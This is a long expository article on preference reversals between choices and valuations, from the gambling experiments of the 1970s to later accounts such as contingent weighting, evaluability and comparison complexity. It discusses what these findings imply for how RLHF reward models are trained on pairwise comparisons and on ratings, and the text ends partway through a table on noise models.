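# Preference reversals in language models and what they mean for reward modeling

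## What a preference reversal is, and why reward models assume there are none

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses option A over option B but gives B a higher price, rating or other value when judging each separately. Psychologists first produced the effect deliberately around 1970, using simple gambles. It matters for language models because developers train them partly on judgments of which answers are better, and collect those judgments sometimes as choices and sometimes as scores. If the two methods can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, what a model learns depends partly on which method the developers used.

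### The original experiments

The standard example comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). One gamble, called the P-bet for its high probability of winning, offers a .99 chance to win $4 and a .01 chance to lose $1. The other, called the $-bet for its large prize, offers a .33 chance to win $16 and a .67 chance to lose $2. Averaged over many plays, the two are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94 per play.

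A researcher can find out which bet a person prefers in at least two ways. In a choice task, the person picks which of two bets they would rather play. In a valuation task, the person says how much each bet is worth, seeing one at a time. Lichtenstein and Slovic mostly used selling prices, meaning the smallest amount the person would accept for a ticket to play the bet if they owned one. Anyone who would rather play the P-bet should ask a higher price for it than for the other bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected otherwise, because in an earlier study they had seen choices follow the probabilities and prices follow the amounts of money. So they built pairs in which one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize.

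In Experiment I, 173 male undergraduates chose one bet from each pair and then, after about an hour of other work, priced the same bets one by one. They didn't play any of the bets. The students chose the P-bet about half the time, but 70% of them never priced a P-bet above its partner. Every time they had chosen the P-bet, 127 of the 173 later gave the $-bet the higher price. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. After each choice, the students also marked how strongly they felt about it. They felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the ones their prices confirmed, so the contradicted choices weren't toss-ups.

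Experiment II asked instead for buying prices, the most a person would pay to play, and the effect weakened. People generally ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers, and the gap was widest for the $-bets. Their selling prices had averaged $3.56 above expected value, while their buying prices were slightly below it. The bets also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, 46 of the 66 students in the analysis reversed at a higher rate in the predicted direction than in the other. The larger set of 49 pairs also made it possible to see what influenced choices and prices. Students were less likely to choose the $-bet when it carried the bigger loss, but the difference in losses barely affected their prices. The size of the prizes affected prices and had essentially no relation to choices.

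Experiment III addressed the objection that students answering imaginary questions don't try very hard. Fourteen men took part individually, using a roulette wheel and playing for real winnings of up to $8. Each went through the choices and the prices three times, with reminders of his earlier answers, and only the third round counted. The experimenter set up the pricing so that a seller did best by naming what the bet was worth to him. The seller names a price, and the wheel then produces a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, he gets the offer; otherwise he plays the bet. Someone who values a bet at $3 but asks for $4 will miss an offer of $3.50, and if he asks for $2 he may have to sell for $2.50. Six of the 14 men reversed every time they had chosen the P-bet, and five more did so sometimes.

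| Experiment | Price asked | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | Choice and price agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, imaginary | Selling | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| II, imaginary | Buying | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| III, real money | Selling | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

These are shares of all choices, including those where the person took the $-bet and so could not reverse in the predicted way. Among choices of the P-bet alone, the reversal rates were about 83%, 51% and 56%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether careless answering alone could produce such lopsided figures and concluded that it could not.

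They then ran the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas and published the results in 1973. Players there bet their own money, according to Braga's (2003) review of this literature, *Preference Reversal*. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) gives a typical pair of bets. The P-bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The $-bet had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. A chip was worth 25 cents, and each bet had an expected value of 9 chips. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they set a higher selling price on the $-bet around 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the P-bet, 87% priced the $-bet higher.

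Economists had reason to hope that these reversals were an artifact. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They listed thirteen possible objections, one of which was that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, which might have made subjects behave oddly. They paid one group of subjects a flat seven dollars. Another group played or sold bets for real money, with a single decision drawn at random for payment so that winnings on one bet could not change a person's appetite for risk on the next. Braga reports that 56% of P-bet choices conflicted with the prices in the flat-fee group, and 70% did in the group with money at stake. The results changed little when Grether and Plott asked for the amount that would leave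 a person indifferent instead of a "selling price," which might have prompted subjects to bargain.

Later skeptics seem to have lowered the rate of reversals by raising the nominal stakes or putting the cash on the desk in front of people, but they didn't eliminate the effect. Slovic credits two studies from the 1990s with eliminating it, in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That result may not help reward modeling, since nobody trades against a person whose scores and choices for chatbot answers disagree. The effect still appears under ordinary conditions. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reproduced it with gambles and found a similar pattern with delayed payments, where people tended to choose the sooner sum but put a higher present value on the later one.

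### What a reversal contradicts

Procedure invariance, which economic theory usually takes for granted, is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same order. Transitivity is the assumption that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference reversal violates at least one of these assumptions.

Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but prices the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5. If procedure invariance holds, each price marks the sum that the person would find exactly as good as the bet. Then:

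1. $3 is as good as the P-bet (from the first price).
2. The P-bet is better than the $-bet (from the choice).
3. The $-bet is as good as $5 (from the second price).
4. By transitivity, $3 is better than $5.

Nobody thinks that $3 is better than $5, so at least one assumption must be false. Either the prices and the choice measure different things, so procedure invariance fails, or they measure the same thing and the person's preferences are circular. Braga points out that the argument for honest pricing as the best policy under random offers also relies on independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, the parts that two gambles have in common don't affect which one a person prefers. Someone who violates it could produce an apparent reversal without violating either of the other two assumptions.

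Someone with these circular preferences can lose money if an experimenter trades on their stated answers. The experimenter can sell them the $-bet for $5, swap it for the P-bet they say they prefer, and buy the P-bet back for $3. The person has then lost $2 without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the men from Experiment III and pressed them to make their answers consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this "money pump." Two refused and said that their original answers reflected how they really felt. One participant said a bet's worth changed for him when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something."

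### How a reward model works

Developers of language models face the same measurement problem on a much larger scale. They want a model to give good answers, but no one can write down a formula for a good answer. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, though, even when they couldn't have written either one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the method into three parts. First, developers collect preferences from people called labelers, who read a prompt with one or more answers and record a judgment. Next, developers use these judgments to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.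 A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started. Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n selection, they sample n answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

The reward model therefore stands in for the labelers on answers that no labeler has read. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, Lambert stresses that its single score has to capture helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the labeler's own psychology and any influence from the wording of the question. The score also has no natural unit, because a reward model trained only on comparisons learns only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave all its predictions unchanged, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out formally.

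### Three formats for a judgment

The format is the way the developers collect a judgment, and three are in common use.

In a pairwise comparison, the labeler sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. In an example from Lambert's lecture, one answer about the capital of France is just "Paris," the other adds some history and the Eiffel Tower, and the labeler picks the longer one. Many interfaces also ask how much better the winner is. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a decision. Early Anthropic work used eight points, but, as in other projects, the developers discarded the extra detail before training and kept only which answer won.

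In a rating, the labeler gives one answer a score on a fixed scale, say 4 out of 5. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products are a crude rating with two values. In a ranking, the labeler puts several answers in order from best to worst. (Lambert uses "ranking" more broadly, for any relative judgment, including a comparison of two answers.)

These labeling tasks resemble the gambling experiments fairly directly. A pairwise comparison is a choice task, and a rating is a valuation task, at least when the labeler sees the answer by itself. A ranking is closer to choice because the labeler sees the answers side by side, but has more of them to keep in mind.

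According to Lambert, most developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. But ratings are often turned into comparisons. One common method, which the builders of the UltraFeedback dataset used, takes several rated answers to a prompt and pairs the highest-rated one with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. The pair is then used in training as a winner and a loser, although no one compared the two answers. This is safe only if a judge who rates one answer higher than another would also choose it in a direct comparison.

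### The assumption of a single score

The conversion looks harmless if every answer has one underlying score that all the formats measure. A labeler then picks the higher-scoring answer in a comparison, gives it the higher number in a rating, and puts it nearer the top of a ranking. Labelers can still make mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model for comparisons, the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, so close pairs can go either way. But the assumption requires these mistakes to scatter around one underlying order, which rules out a format that systematically favors certain kinds of answers over others.

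Giving each answer a single score assumes both of the principles that a preference reversal puts in conflict. Scores are transitive, so if A scores above B and B scores above C, A scores above C. An answer's score also can't depend on how someone was asked about it. Suppose a labeler prefers a short, correct answer to a longer, more polished one when shown both together, but rates the short one 4 and the polished one 5 when shown them separately. A reward model trained on the comparison should score the short answer higher, while one trained on the ratings should score the polished answer higher. Both could fit their own data perfectly and still push a language model in opposite directions.

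*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the assumption strong and adds that preferences vary between people, so one score may not represent a whole group of labelers. But labelers can disagree with each other even when each is consistent, whereas a reversal is an inconsistency within one person's judgments. Lambert goes further and argues that RLHF relies on a classic theorem of utility theory whose conditions essentially never hold for this kind of data, since people's preferences drift, depend on context and can be intransitive. He may well be right about the theorem, but a single score could still be useful, because an approximation can violate the theorem's axioms and still put most answers in the right order. Finding out how often the formats disagree, and in which direction, requires data.

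The gambling experiments can't show by themselves whether ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers will agree. Answers to a prompt have no stated probabilities or prizes, and a rating from 1 to 5 is not a price in dollars. In the earlier work that led Lichtenstein and Slovic to their prediction, ratings of a gamble's attractiveness agreed with choices because both followed the probabilities, while selling prices differed from both. That result by itself might suggest that ratings and comparisons of answers will agree fairly well. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's valuation task also differed from their choice task in that people saw each bet alone, as a labeler does when rating a single answer.

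Slovic reads the reversal literature as evidence that people often construct a preference while answering the question, rather than recalling one they already hold, as is usually assumed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to labelers and distinguishes several sources of variability that a standard statistical model would treat as the same. A labeler may weigh legitimate considerations differently in different contexts, may have no real view and answer with whatever comes to mind, or may be swayed by something like wording or presentation order, which a reward model should not learn. A contradiction between a rating and a comparison could come from any of these, and the right response depends on which one it is.

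### Labelers and language models

Human labelers and language models have to be tested separately for preference reversals when they judge answers, because a model could contradict itself in cases where people are consistent, or the other way around.

There is evidence of reversals in models, at least for gambles. A 2026 experiment on four language models, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, found the classic pattern of choosing the P-bet but pricing the $-bet higher. This matters for reward modeling because models now produce much of the data that reward models learn from. A model judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a human labeler, at far lower cost. The publisher Manning, summarizing a chapter on synthetic data, describes hybrid arrangements in which people handle the difficult or sensitive cases and models supply most of the data.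 Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the picture for preference data as mixed, since academic studies find that model-made labels perform comparably to human ones, while the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

Manning's summary also describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and model labels as low in noise and high in bias. If that is roughly correct, a model judge that reverses its preferences could damage a dataset more than a person who reverses equally often. Careless human errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a judge that consistently favors one kind of answer in comparisons and another in ratings will repeat the contradiction across the whole dataset, and collecting more labels from it won't help.

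## Why choices and valuations disagree

A reversal can happen because someone's preferences are circular or because they price options higher or lower than their choices imply, and the reversal alone isn't enough to tell which. Knowing which cause is more common, and why, helps predict which pairs will reverse.

### Checking the prices against cash

In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities by adding a third option, a sure sum of money X between the two prices. If someone priced the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5, X could be $4. The person then chooses between the two bets, between the P-bet and $4, and between the $-bet and $4. If both prices were accurate, the person would take $4 over the P-bet, and the $-bet over $4.

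Participants chose the P-bet 74% of the time but gave it the higher price only 34% of the time. Standard reversals made up 45% of all responses and opposite reversals 4%, so people contradicted about six in ten of their P-bet choices. Tversky and colleagues then took the standard reversals in which X fell between the two prices and sorted them by the choices people made against cash:

| P-bet or $4? | $-bet or $4? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
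|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $-bet | Circular choices | 10.0% |
| $4 | $4 | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| P-bet | $-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| P-bet | $4 | Both mispriced | 18.4% |

In the first row, the choices alone form a cycle: the P-bet beats the $-bet, the $-bet beats $4, and $4 beats the P-bet. Only a tenth of the reversals followed this pattern. In the second row, the person said the $-bet was worth $5 but then chose $4 over it. About 84% of the reversals involved an overpriced $-bet, counting both this row and the last.

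Tversky and colleagues also avoided the objection about the independence axiom by replacing random offers with a payment rule under which a person plays whichever of two bets they priced higher, so only the order of the prices matters. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016) tested both rules and found many more standard reversals than opposite ones under each.

Calling the $-bet "overpriced" treats people's choices as the benchmark. Its prices are too high to fit those choices, which would also be true if people undervalued the bet when choosing. But most people's choices were at least consistent with each other, so the main thing to explain is why people price long shots so high.

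### The pull of the prize

One explanation is scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to an attribute expressed in the same units as the response. A bet's price and prize are both in dollars, while the probability of winning has to be converted. The prize therefore counts for more when people name a price than when they choose between bets.

Anchoring is a more specific version of this idea. A person pricing a bet may start from the prize and adjust downward for the chance of not winning it, but stop too soon. Suppose the P-bet offers an 84% chance of $20 and the $-bet offers a 24% chance of $70. Both are worth $16.80 on average. Someone who adjusts 90% of the way from the prize to the average will price the P-bet at $17.12 and the $-bet at $22.12. Both adjustments fall short by 10%, but the $-bet's prize is much further from its average, so the $-bet is overpriced by more.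 The pairs most likely to reverse therefore have similar average values and very different prizes.

The prices may also be high because someone who imagines owning a bet sees selling it as a possible loss of the prize, which would be a bigger loss for the $-bet. This might help explain why Lichtenstein and Slovic found a weaker effect with buying prices.

If naming amounts of money causes reversals, people who evaluate the bets without doing so should reverse less often. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this with 215 students in three groups. One group priced the bets individually. Another ranked them in sets of six by how much they would like to play them, and the third ranked them in sets of six by minimum selling price without stating the price. In both ranking groups, standard reversals were so much rarer that the opposite kind outnumbered them, so thinking about selling prices wasn't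 enough to produce the usual pattern. However, the ranking groups also saw six bets at once, which may explain part of the difference.

### Weights that depend on the task

Scale compatibility explains why people give the prize more weight when setting prices. A second tendency, the prominence effect, is to give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when valuing.

Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic demonstrated this disagreement in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) with two candidates for a job as a production engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, while Candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people chose A, who was better at the more important skill. Other participants did a matching task, filling in a missing score to make the candidates equally attractive. Their numbers typically implied a preference for B. One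 plausible reason is that knowing who is better at the more important skill is enough to make a choice but doesn't help anyone produce a number.

They proposed that the weights people put on attributes depend on the task. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, give the formula for a gamble with probability p of winning amount a:

U = log p + α log a

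Here α is the weight on the prize relative to the probability, and it can differ between choices and prices. Kim and colleagues had 24 people make 100 choices and price 100 single gambles, then estimated α for each task. α averaged 0.77 in choices and 1.03 in prices.

These weights can be applied to the 84% chance of $20 and the 24% chance of $70. The P-bet is 3.5 times as likely to pay, and the $-bet pays 3.5 times as much, so the two advantages are equal on a log scale. The P-bet wins whenever α is below 1 and the $-bet wins whenever it is above 1:

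| Task | α | U of P-bet | U of $-bet | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.77 | 2.13 | 1.84 | P-bet |
| Price | 1.03 | 2.91 | 2.95 | $-bet |

The formula also predicts when the reversal will disappear. With everything else fixed, the P-bet ranks higher in both tasks if the larger prize drops below about $67, and the $-bet does if the prize rises above about $102. In general, a pair reverses when neither option's advantage is large enough to rank it higher under both sets of weights.

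The formula predicts the size of the gap much less well. With α at 1.03, it implies prices of about $18.40 and $19.10 for these two bets. But when participants chose the P-bet both times they saw a pair, they priced the $-bet $10.37 higher on average. A modest change in weights can reproduce the direction of the effect, but something else, perhaps anchoring, seems to make it so large. Kim and colleagues also note a debate about whether the prominence effect applies to gambles at all, since it isn't obvious that everyone considers probability the more important attribute.

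The case for prominence is stronger outside gambling. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods. People tended to choose cleaner air but were willing to pay more for the better goods. Irwin and colleagues attribute this to prominence and compatibility together, because air quality seems more important and a consumer product is easier to price.

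### Ratings are not prices

Labelers give ratings, not prices, and the two can differ sharply, as Mellers, Chang and colleagues found in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* (1992). Forty-eight students judged 36 gambles in several ways. They rated how attractive each gamble was from 0 to 80, gave buying and selling prices, and picked between pairs while saying how strongly they preferred the winner. In 55 of the possible pairs, the two gambles had about the same average value. The P-bet came out ahead in this share of those pairs, based on median responses:

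| Method | P-bet ahead |
|---|---|
| Selling price | 2% |
| Buying price | 25% |
| Strength of preference | 60% |
| Attractiveness rating | 89% |

Ratings favored the P-bet more than direct comparisons did, while prices favored the $-bet more. In 20% of the pairs, students preferred the $-bet in a comparison but rated the P-bet higher, and the reverse never happened. A second group of students, whose payment rewarded ordering the bets the same way every time, produced much the same results.

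Mellers and colleagues think that people use different rules in different tasks, which they call a change of process. In their account, people add probability and prize when rating a gamble but multiply them when pricing it. A 94% chance of $3 is worth about as much on average as a 5% chance of $56.70, but it got the higher rating, since under addition a high probability raises the rating by the same amount however small the prize is. When comparing two gambles, people seem to give an attribute more weight if the gambles differ a lot on it. Contingent weighting, a rival account, keeps one rule across tasks and changes the weights.

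Ratings don't always land beyond choices, though. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that ratings of options with two attributes, such as price and quality, fell between choices on one side and matching and monetary values on the other. The direction in which ratings differ from choices depends on the attributes, so there is no general rule.

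### Judging together and judging alone

All of these explanations rely on a change in the question. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews reversals that appear even when the question stays the same. They occur between joint evaluation, where people judge the options side by side, and separate evaluation, where they judge each one alone.

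In one study, students said what salary they would pay a programmer who had to know an unfamiliar language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200 compared with $31,200. When each student saw only one candidate, the experienced programmer was offered less, $26,800 compared with $32,700 for the one with better grades.

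Hsee and colleagues explain this with the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that an attribute has little effect in separate evaluation if people can't tell whether its value is good or bad. Students know what a 4.9 average means, but they don't know whether 70 KY programs is a lot until they see someone who has written 10. Seeing both candidates makes the number of programs meaningful, but adds little to what students already knew about grades.

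A study of CD players supports this explanation. One player had less sound distortion (.003% against .01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). People who saw both players would pay more for the one with clearer sound ($228 against $204), but among people who saw only one, those shown the larger-capacity player would pay more ($256 against $212). The reversal disappeared when the experimenter told other participants the range of distortion on the market. The player with clearer sound then got the higher price whether participants saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

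Without a reference point, separate judgments can be almost uninformative. Hsee and colleagues asked students to rate an applicant from 0 to 10 by their score on an invented exam. When students knew nothing about the distribution of scores, the average rating was 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

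Switching from joint to separate evaluation can cause a reversal on its own, and so can changing the response scale. The CD players show the effect of presentation alone, because everyone named a price. Hsee and colleagues cite experiments by Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson that show the effect of the scale alone, because everyone saw the products together. Participants who chose between the products favored cheaper, lower-quality ones, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each one favored products like a $179 Panasonic.

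The standard gambling experiment changes both the type of response and the number of options shown together. Switching from pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers to ratings of single answers does the same. If the two formats give different results, a developer can't tell from those data whether the rating scale or the missing second answer is responsible. Asking labelers to rate both answers side by side would help separate these causes.

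### Stable preferences and hard comparisons

The explanations so far suggest that people's preferences, or at least the weights behind them, change with the task. Shubatt and Yang argue in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* that even stable preferences could produce reversals, because some options are hard to compare.

In their model, each option has a fixed value, but a person gets only a noisy signal about which of two options is better. The clarity of the signal depends on the difference in value between the options divided by a measure of how dissimilar they are. This ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, so there is no tradeoff.

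Their main example pits a 94% chance of $4.75 against a 19% chance of $23.50. Each is worth about $4.47 on average. Suppose someone who cares only about average winnings compares each bet with a sure $3. Both bets are better by $1.47, but they aren't equally easy to judge:

1. The P-bet beats $3 by $1.75 with a 94% chance and falls short by $3 with a 6% chance. The average size of these differences is $1.83, so the ratio is 1.47/1.83, or about 0.80.
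2. The $-bet beats $3 by $20.50 with a 19% chance and falls short by $3 with an 81% chance. The average size is $6.33, so the ratio is about 0.23.

Someone who can't tell where a bet belongs in a list of prices will tend to put it near the middle. The plausible prices for the $-bet run from nothing to $23.50, with a midpoint of $11.75, so uncertainty pushes its price up. The midpoint for the P-bet is about $2.38, which pushes its price slightly down, if at all. In a direct choice, people still make mistakes, but no list distorts the answer, so they choose the better option more often than not. This fits Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's finding that most reversals involved an overpriced $-bet and a smaller share an underpriced P-bet.

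The model also predicts that measuring value in a different unit would remove the reversal. An experimenter can ask what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet, instead of asking for a price. A 19% chance of $23.50 is then easy to value because it is already close to a chance of winning $24. The 94% chance of $4.75 is harder to value, and uncertainty pushes its value up toward the middle of the list.

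Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people, who chose between bets and then valued them either in money or as chances of winning $24. The usual reversal appeared with money. When people used chances of winning, their average valuations favored the P-bets, as the choices did, so the overall contradiction disappeared. Another experiment, with 152 people, used delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. The overall contradiction also disappeared there when people valued a payment by naming the delay at which $27.50 would be just as good, instead of naming an equally good sum of money today.

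This is good evidence that the unit matters, but it doesn't rule out scale compatibility, because the two accounts make the same predictions in both experiments. Scale compatibility also predicts that people will give more weight to probability, and so favor the P-bet, when the response is a probability, and that they will give more weight to delay when the response is a delay.

People's reported uncertainty is better evidence for the complexity account. Those who valued bets in money reported 56% more uncertainty about the $-bets than about the P-bets, while those who valued them in probabilities reported 16% less. When people gave values in money, those with above-median uncertainty also had a reversal rate about 16 percentage points higher, for both gambles and delayed payments. The evidence for this link is weak for gambles (p = 0.065), and uncertainty may not cause the reversals.

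The model's account of direct choices has more support, including from an experiment on phone plans that may resemble comparing written answers more than the other studies do. Participants had to find the cheaper plan for a customer with known data use, and saw some problems twice. They contradicted themselves about 5% of the time when one plan was close to being better in every respect, and more than four times as often when the tradeoffs were greatest. The difference remained after Shubatt and Yang controlled for how much money was at stake.

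### Where people look and how long they take

Eye movements give some support to the idea that people weigh attributes differently in different tasks. Kim and colleagues found that, during choices, participants looked at a gamble's probability an average of 4.3 times and at its prize 3.9 times. During pricing, they looked at the probability 6.1 times and at the prize 6.7 times. The shift is in the expected direction, but small. It also doesn't closely match the estimated weights, which were almost equal in pricing even though participants looked more at the prize. And looking more at an attribute could be a result of caring about it rather than the cause.

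Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) ran a cleaner test by changing the task only slightly. In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, they compared evaluations in money with evaluations that did not mention money, and found that the change shifted people's attention.

The time people take to choose suggests that close calls also contribute to reversals. In the experiments by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, people generally took longer to choose the P-bet when their prices contradicted that choice than when their prices confirmed it. When the prices came after the choices, the difference was roughly 9 to 12%, after controlling for features of the pairs. People usually take longer when two options seem about equally good, and in those cases a small pricing error is enough to reverse which bet is priced higher. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that imprecise prices create reversals,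 while overpricing of the $-bet makes most of them go in the same direction. Their ranking experiment is consistent with this, because the usual lopsided pattern vanished but people still took longer over the choices they contradicted. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, however, felt as strongly about their contradicted choices as about the others, which is a little hard to reconcile with this explanation. Perhaps people can be slow to decide and still feel sure afterward.

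The same experiment also suggests that a valuation task can affect how people choose. Although the choice task was identical, the students who ranked bets with no mention of prices took a median of 9.6 seconds per choice, compared with 13.4 seconds for those who priced them.

### Predictions for judging text

None of these experiments involved chatbot answers, so the following are predictions about what labelers would do.

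Scale compatibility should matter less for text than for gambles, because nothing in an answer is expressed in rating points. Answers with countable features would be an exception. A labeler might give too much weight to the number of steps an answer completes or requirements it meets, because those counts convert easily into a score.

The prominence effect should make comparisons depend more than ratings do on whatever labelers consider most important. If the guidelines put accuracy first, for example, an accurate but clumsy answer should do better in comparisons than in ratings, where tone and organization would count for relatively more.

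Evaluability probably gives the most useful prediction. Spelling, tone and formatting are easy to judge in a single answer. Omissions and confident errors are harder to notice until another answer includes the missing point or contradicts the claim. Polished answers with hidden gaps should therefore do better in separate ratings than in comparisons. But joint evaluation won't always reward the right things, because differences in length are also easier to see side by side, and labelers who take length as a sign of effort may reward it more. Giving labelers examples of poor and excellent answers should shrink the disagreement, as telling people the range of distortion did for the CD players.

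Mellers and colleagues propose that people add up separate qualities when they rate. If so, an answer with a fatal mistake should still get points for everything else. The mistake should count more heavily when people compare the answer with a correct one that is otherwise similar, because the mistake would be the main difference between them.

The complexity account predicts a reversal whose direction depends on how good the answers are. It predicts that labelers will give middling scores to answers they find hard to assess, such as long technical proofs. If both answers are excellent, the one that's harder to assess should score too low, and if both are poor, it should score too high. Comparisons should be least consistent when each answer has large advantages over the other, but the errors shouldn't favor either kind of answer.

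## How to tell a reversal from noise

Someone with a stable preference can still contradict it by accident. A person who slightly prefers the P-bet may misread a question or name a price a dollar too high, which makes their choice and their prices inconsistent. Such accidents can produce more contradictions in one direction than the other if one task is noisier, so a lopsided pattern doesn't necessarily rule them out. Researchers have often argued that it does, because they expect accidents to go both ways.

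### A model with two error rates

Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out a simple version of the noise explanation. It assumes that a share p of people truly prefer the P-bet, and that each person's choices and prices come from the same preference. People choose the wrong bet at rate r and, independently, price the two bets in the wrong order at rate s.

A standard reversal can then happen in two ways. Someone who truly prefers the P-bet chooses correctly and prices wrongly, or someone who truly prefers the $-bet chooses wrongly and prices correctly. The opposite reversal works the same way with the bets swapped:

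- Choose the P-bet, price the $-bet higher: p(1−r)s + (1−p)r(1−s)
- Choose the $-bet, price the P-bet higher: pr(1−s) + (1−p)(1−r)s

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p(s−r) − (1−p)(s−r), so:

gap between the two kinds of reversal = (2p−1)(s−r)

The gap between the rates of standard and opposite reversals is zero if both tasks have the same error rate, or if exactly half of people prefer each bet. Otherwise, noise alone makes one kind of reversal more common than the other. For example, if 80% of people prefer the P-bet, and errors affect 10% of choices and 30% of prices, then standard reversals will make up 23% of responses and opposite ones 11%, even though nobody's preference has changed.

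In Experiment I the figures were 42.5% and 3.1%, a gap of 39.4 percentage points. Whether errors could produce a gap that large depends on two other numbers. Let c be the share of choices that went to the P-bet, which was .510, and v the share of pairs in which the P-bet got the higher price, which was .116. In the two-error model:

c − ½ = (2p−1)(½−r)

v − ½ = (2p−1)(½−s)

Errors pull each share toward one half, but they can't push it past one half unless people are wrong more often than they are right. In Experiment I, c was above one half and v was below it. If most students truly preferred the $-bet, more than half of their choices must have been mistakes. If most truly preferred the P-bet, they must have priced the bets in the wrong order at least 88% of the time. Carelessness can't plausibly explain either error rate, because random answers would be wrong only about half the time.

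Even these error rates don't fit the full results. Choices and prices agreed 54.4% of the time. Agreement above one half requires r and s to be on the same side of one half, but the values of c and v require them to be on opposite sides. Lichtenstein and Slovic had the same problem when they solved for p, because p(1−p) would have to equal .295 and it can't exceed .25.

Their formal test is less convincing. Because .295 is close to .25, they set p to one half, where the model predicts equal numbers of both reversals regardless of the error rates. The data from all three experiments clearly contradicted that prediction. But one half is the only value of p at which unequal error rates can't make those numbers differ, so the test left out the most interesting version of the noise explanation, in which they do.

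The result for Experiment I also depends on c being .510, barely above one half. If it had been .490, the model could have fit the data only with a choice error rate of at least 48.7%, meaning that students priced the bets fairly accurately but chose almost at random. That is possible, but odd given that 65% of them never marked a preference as "slight." The figures from Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 74% and 34%, are harder to explain as noise, because at least 74% of choices or at least 66% of price orderings would have to be wrong.

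### When people differ in how noisy they are

The two-error model gives everyone the same error rates. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, dropped that assumption and asked which combinations of c and v stable preferences can produce. They started with one person who compares a safer option with a riskier one many times. (In the classic pairs, the P-bet is the safer option.)

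One model of noisy choice assumes that a person has a fixed value for the riskier option, and that random noise shifts it up or down each time. The noise can be larger in one task than in the other, but it must be symmetric, meaning the person is as likely to err upward as downward. Then someone who truly prefers the safer option will choose it at least half the time and also value it more highly at least half the time. The two frequencies can differ a lot, say 95% and 60%, but they must be on the same side of 50%.

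The same-side condition depends on the noise being symmetric. If someone's valuations are usually a little too high and occasionally far too low, they could be right on average but still put the options in the wrong order most of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if noise only has to average out to zero, stable preferences can produce any combination of frequencies. In Shubatt and Yang's complexity account, errors in pricing the $-bet don't even average out to zero, because they lean upward. A violation of the same-side condition therefore rules out symmetric noise, but it doesn't prove that the person has two different preferences.

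The condition becomes looser when a researcher pools different people. Consider a group in which half the members prefer the safer option and half prefer the riskier one:

| | Choose the safer option | Value the safer option higher |
|---|---|---|
| Members who prefer the safer option | 95% | 60% |
| Members who prefer the riskier option | 40% | 10% |
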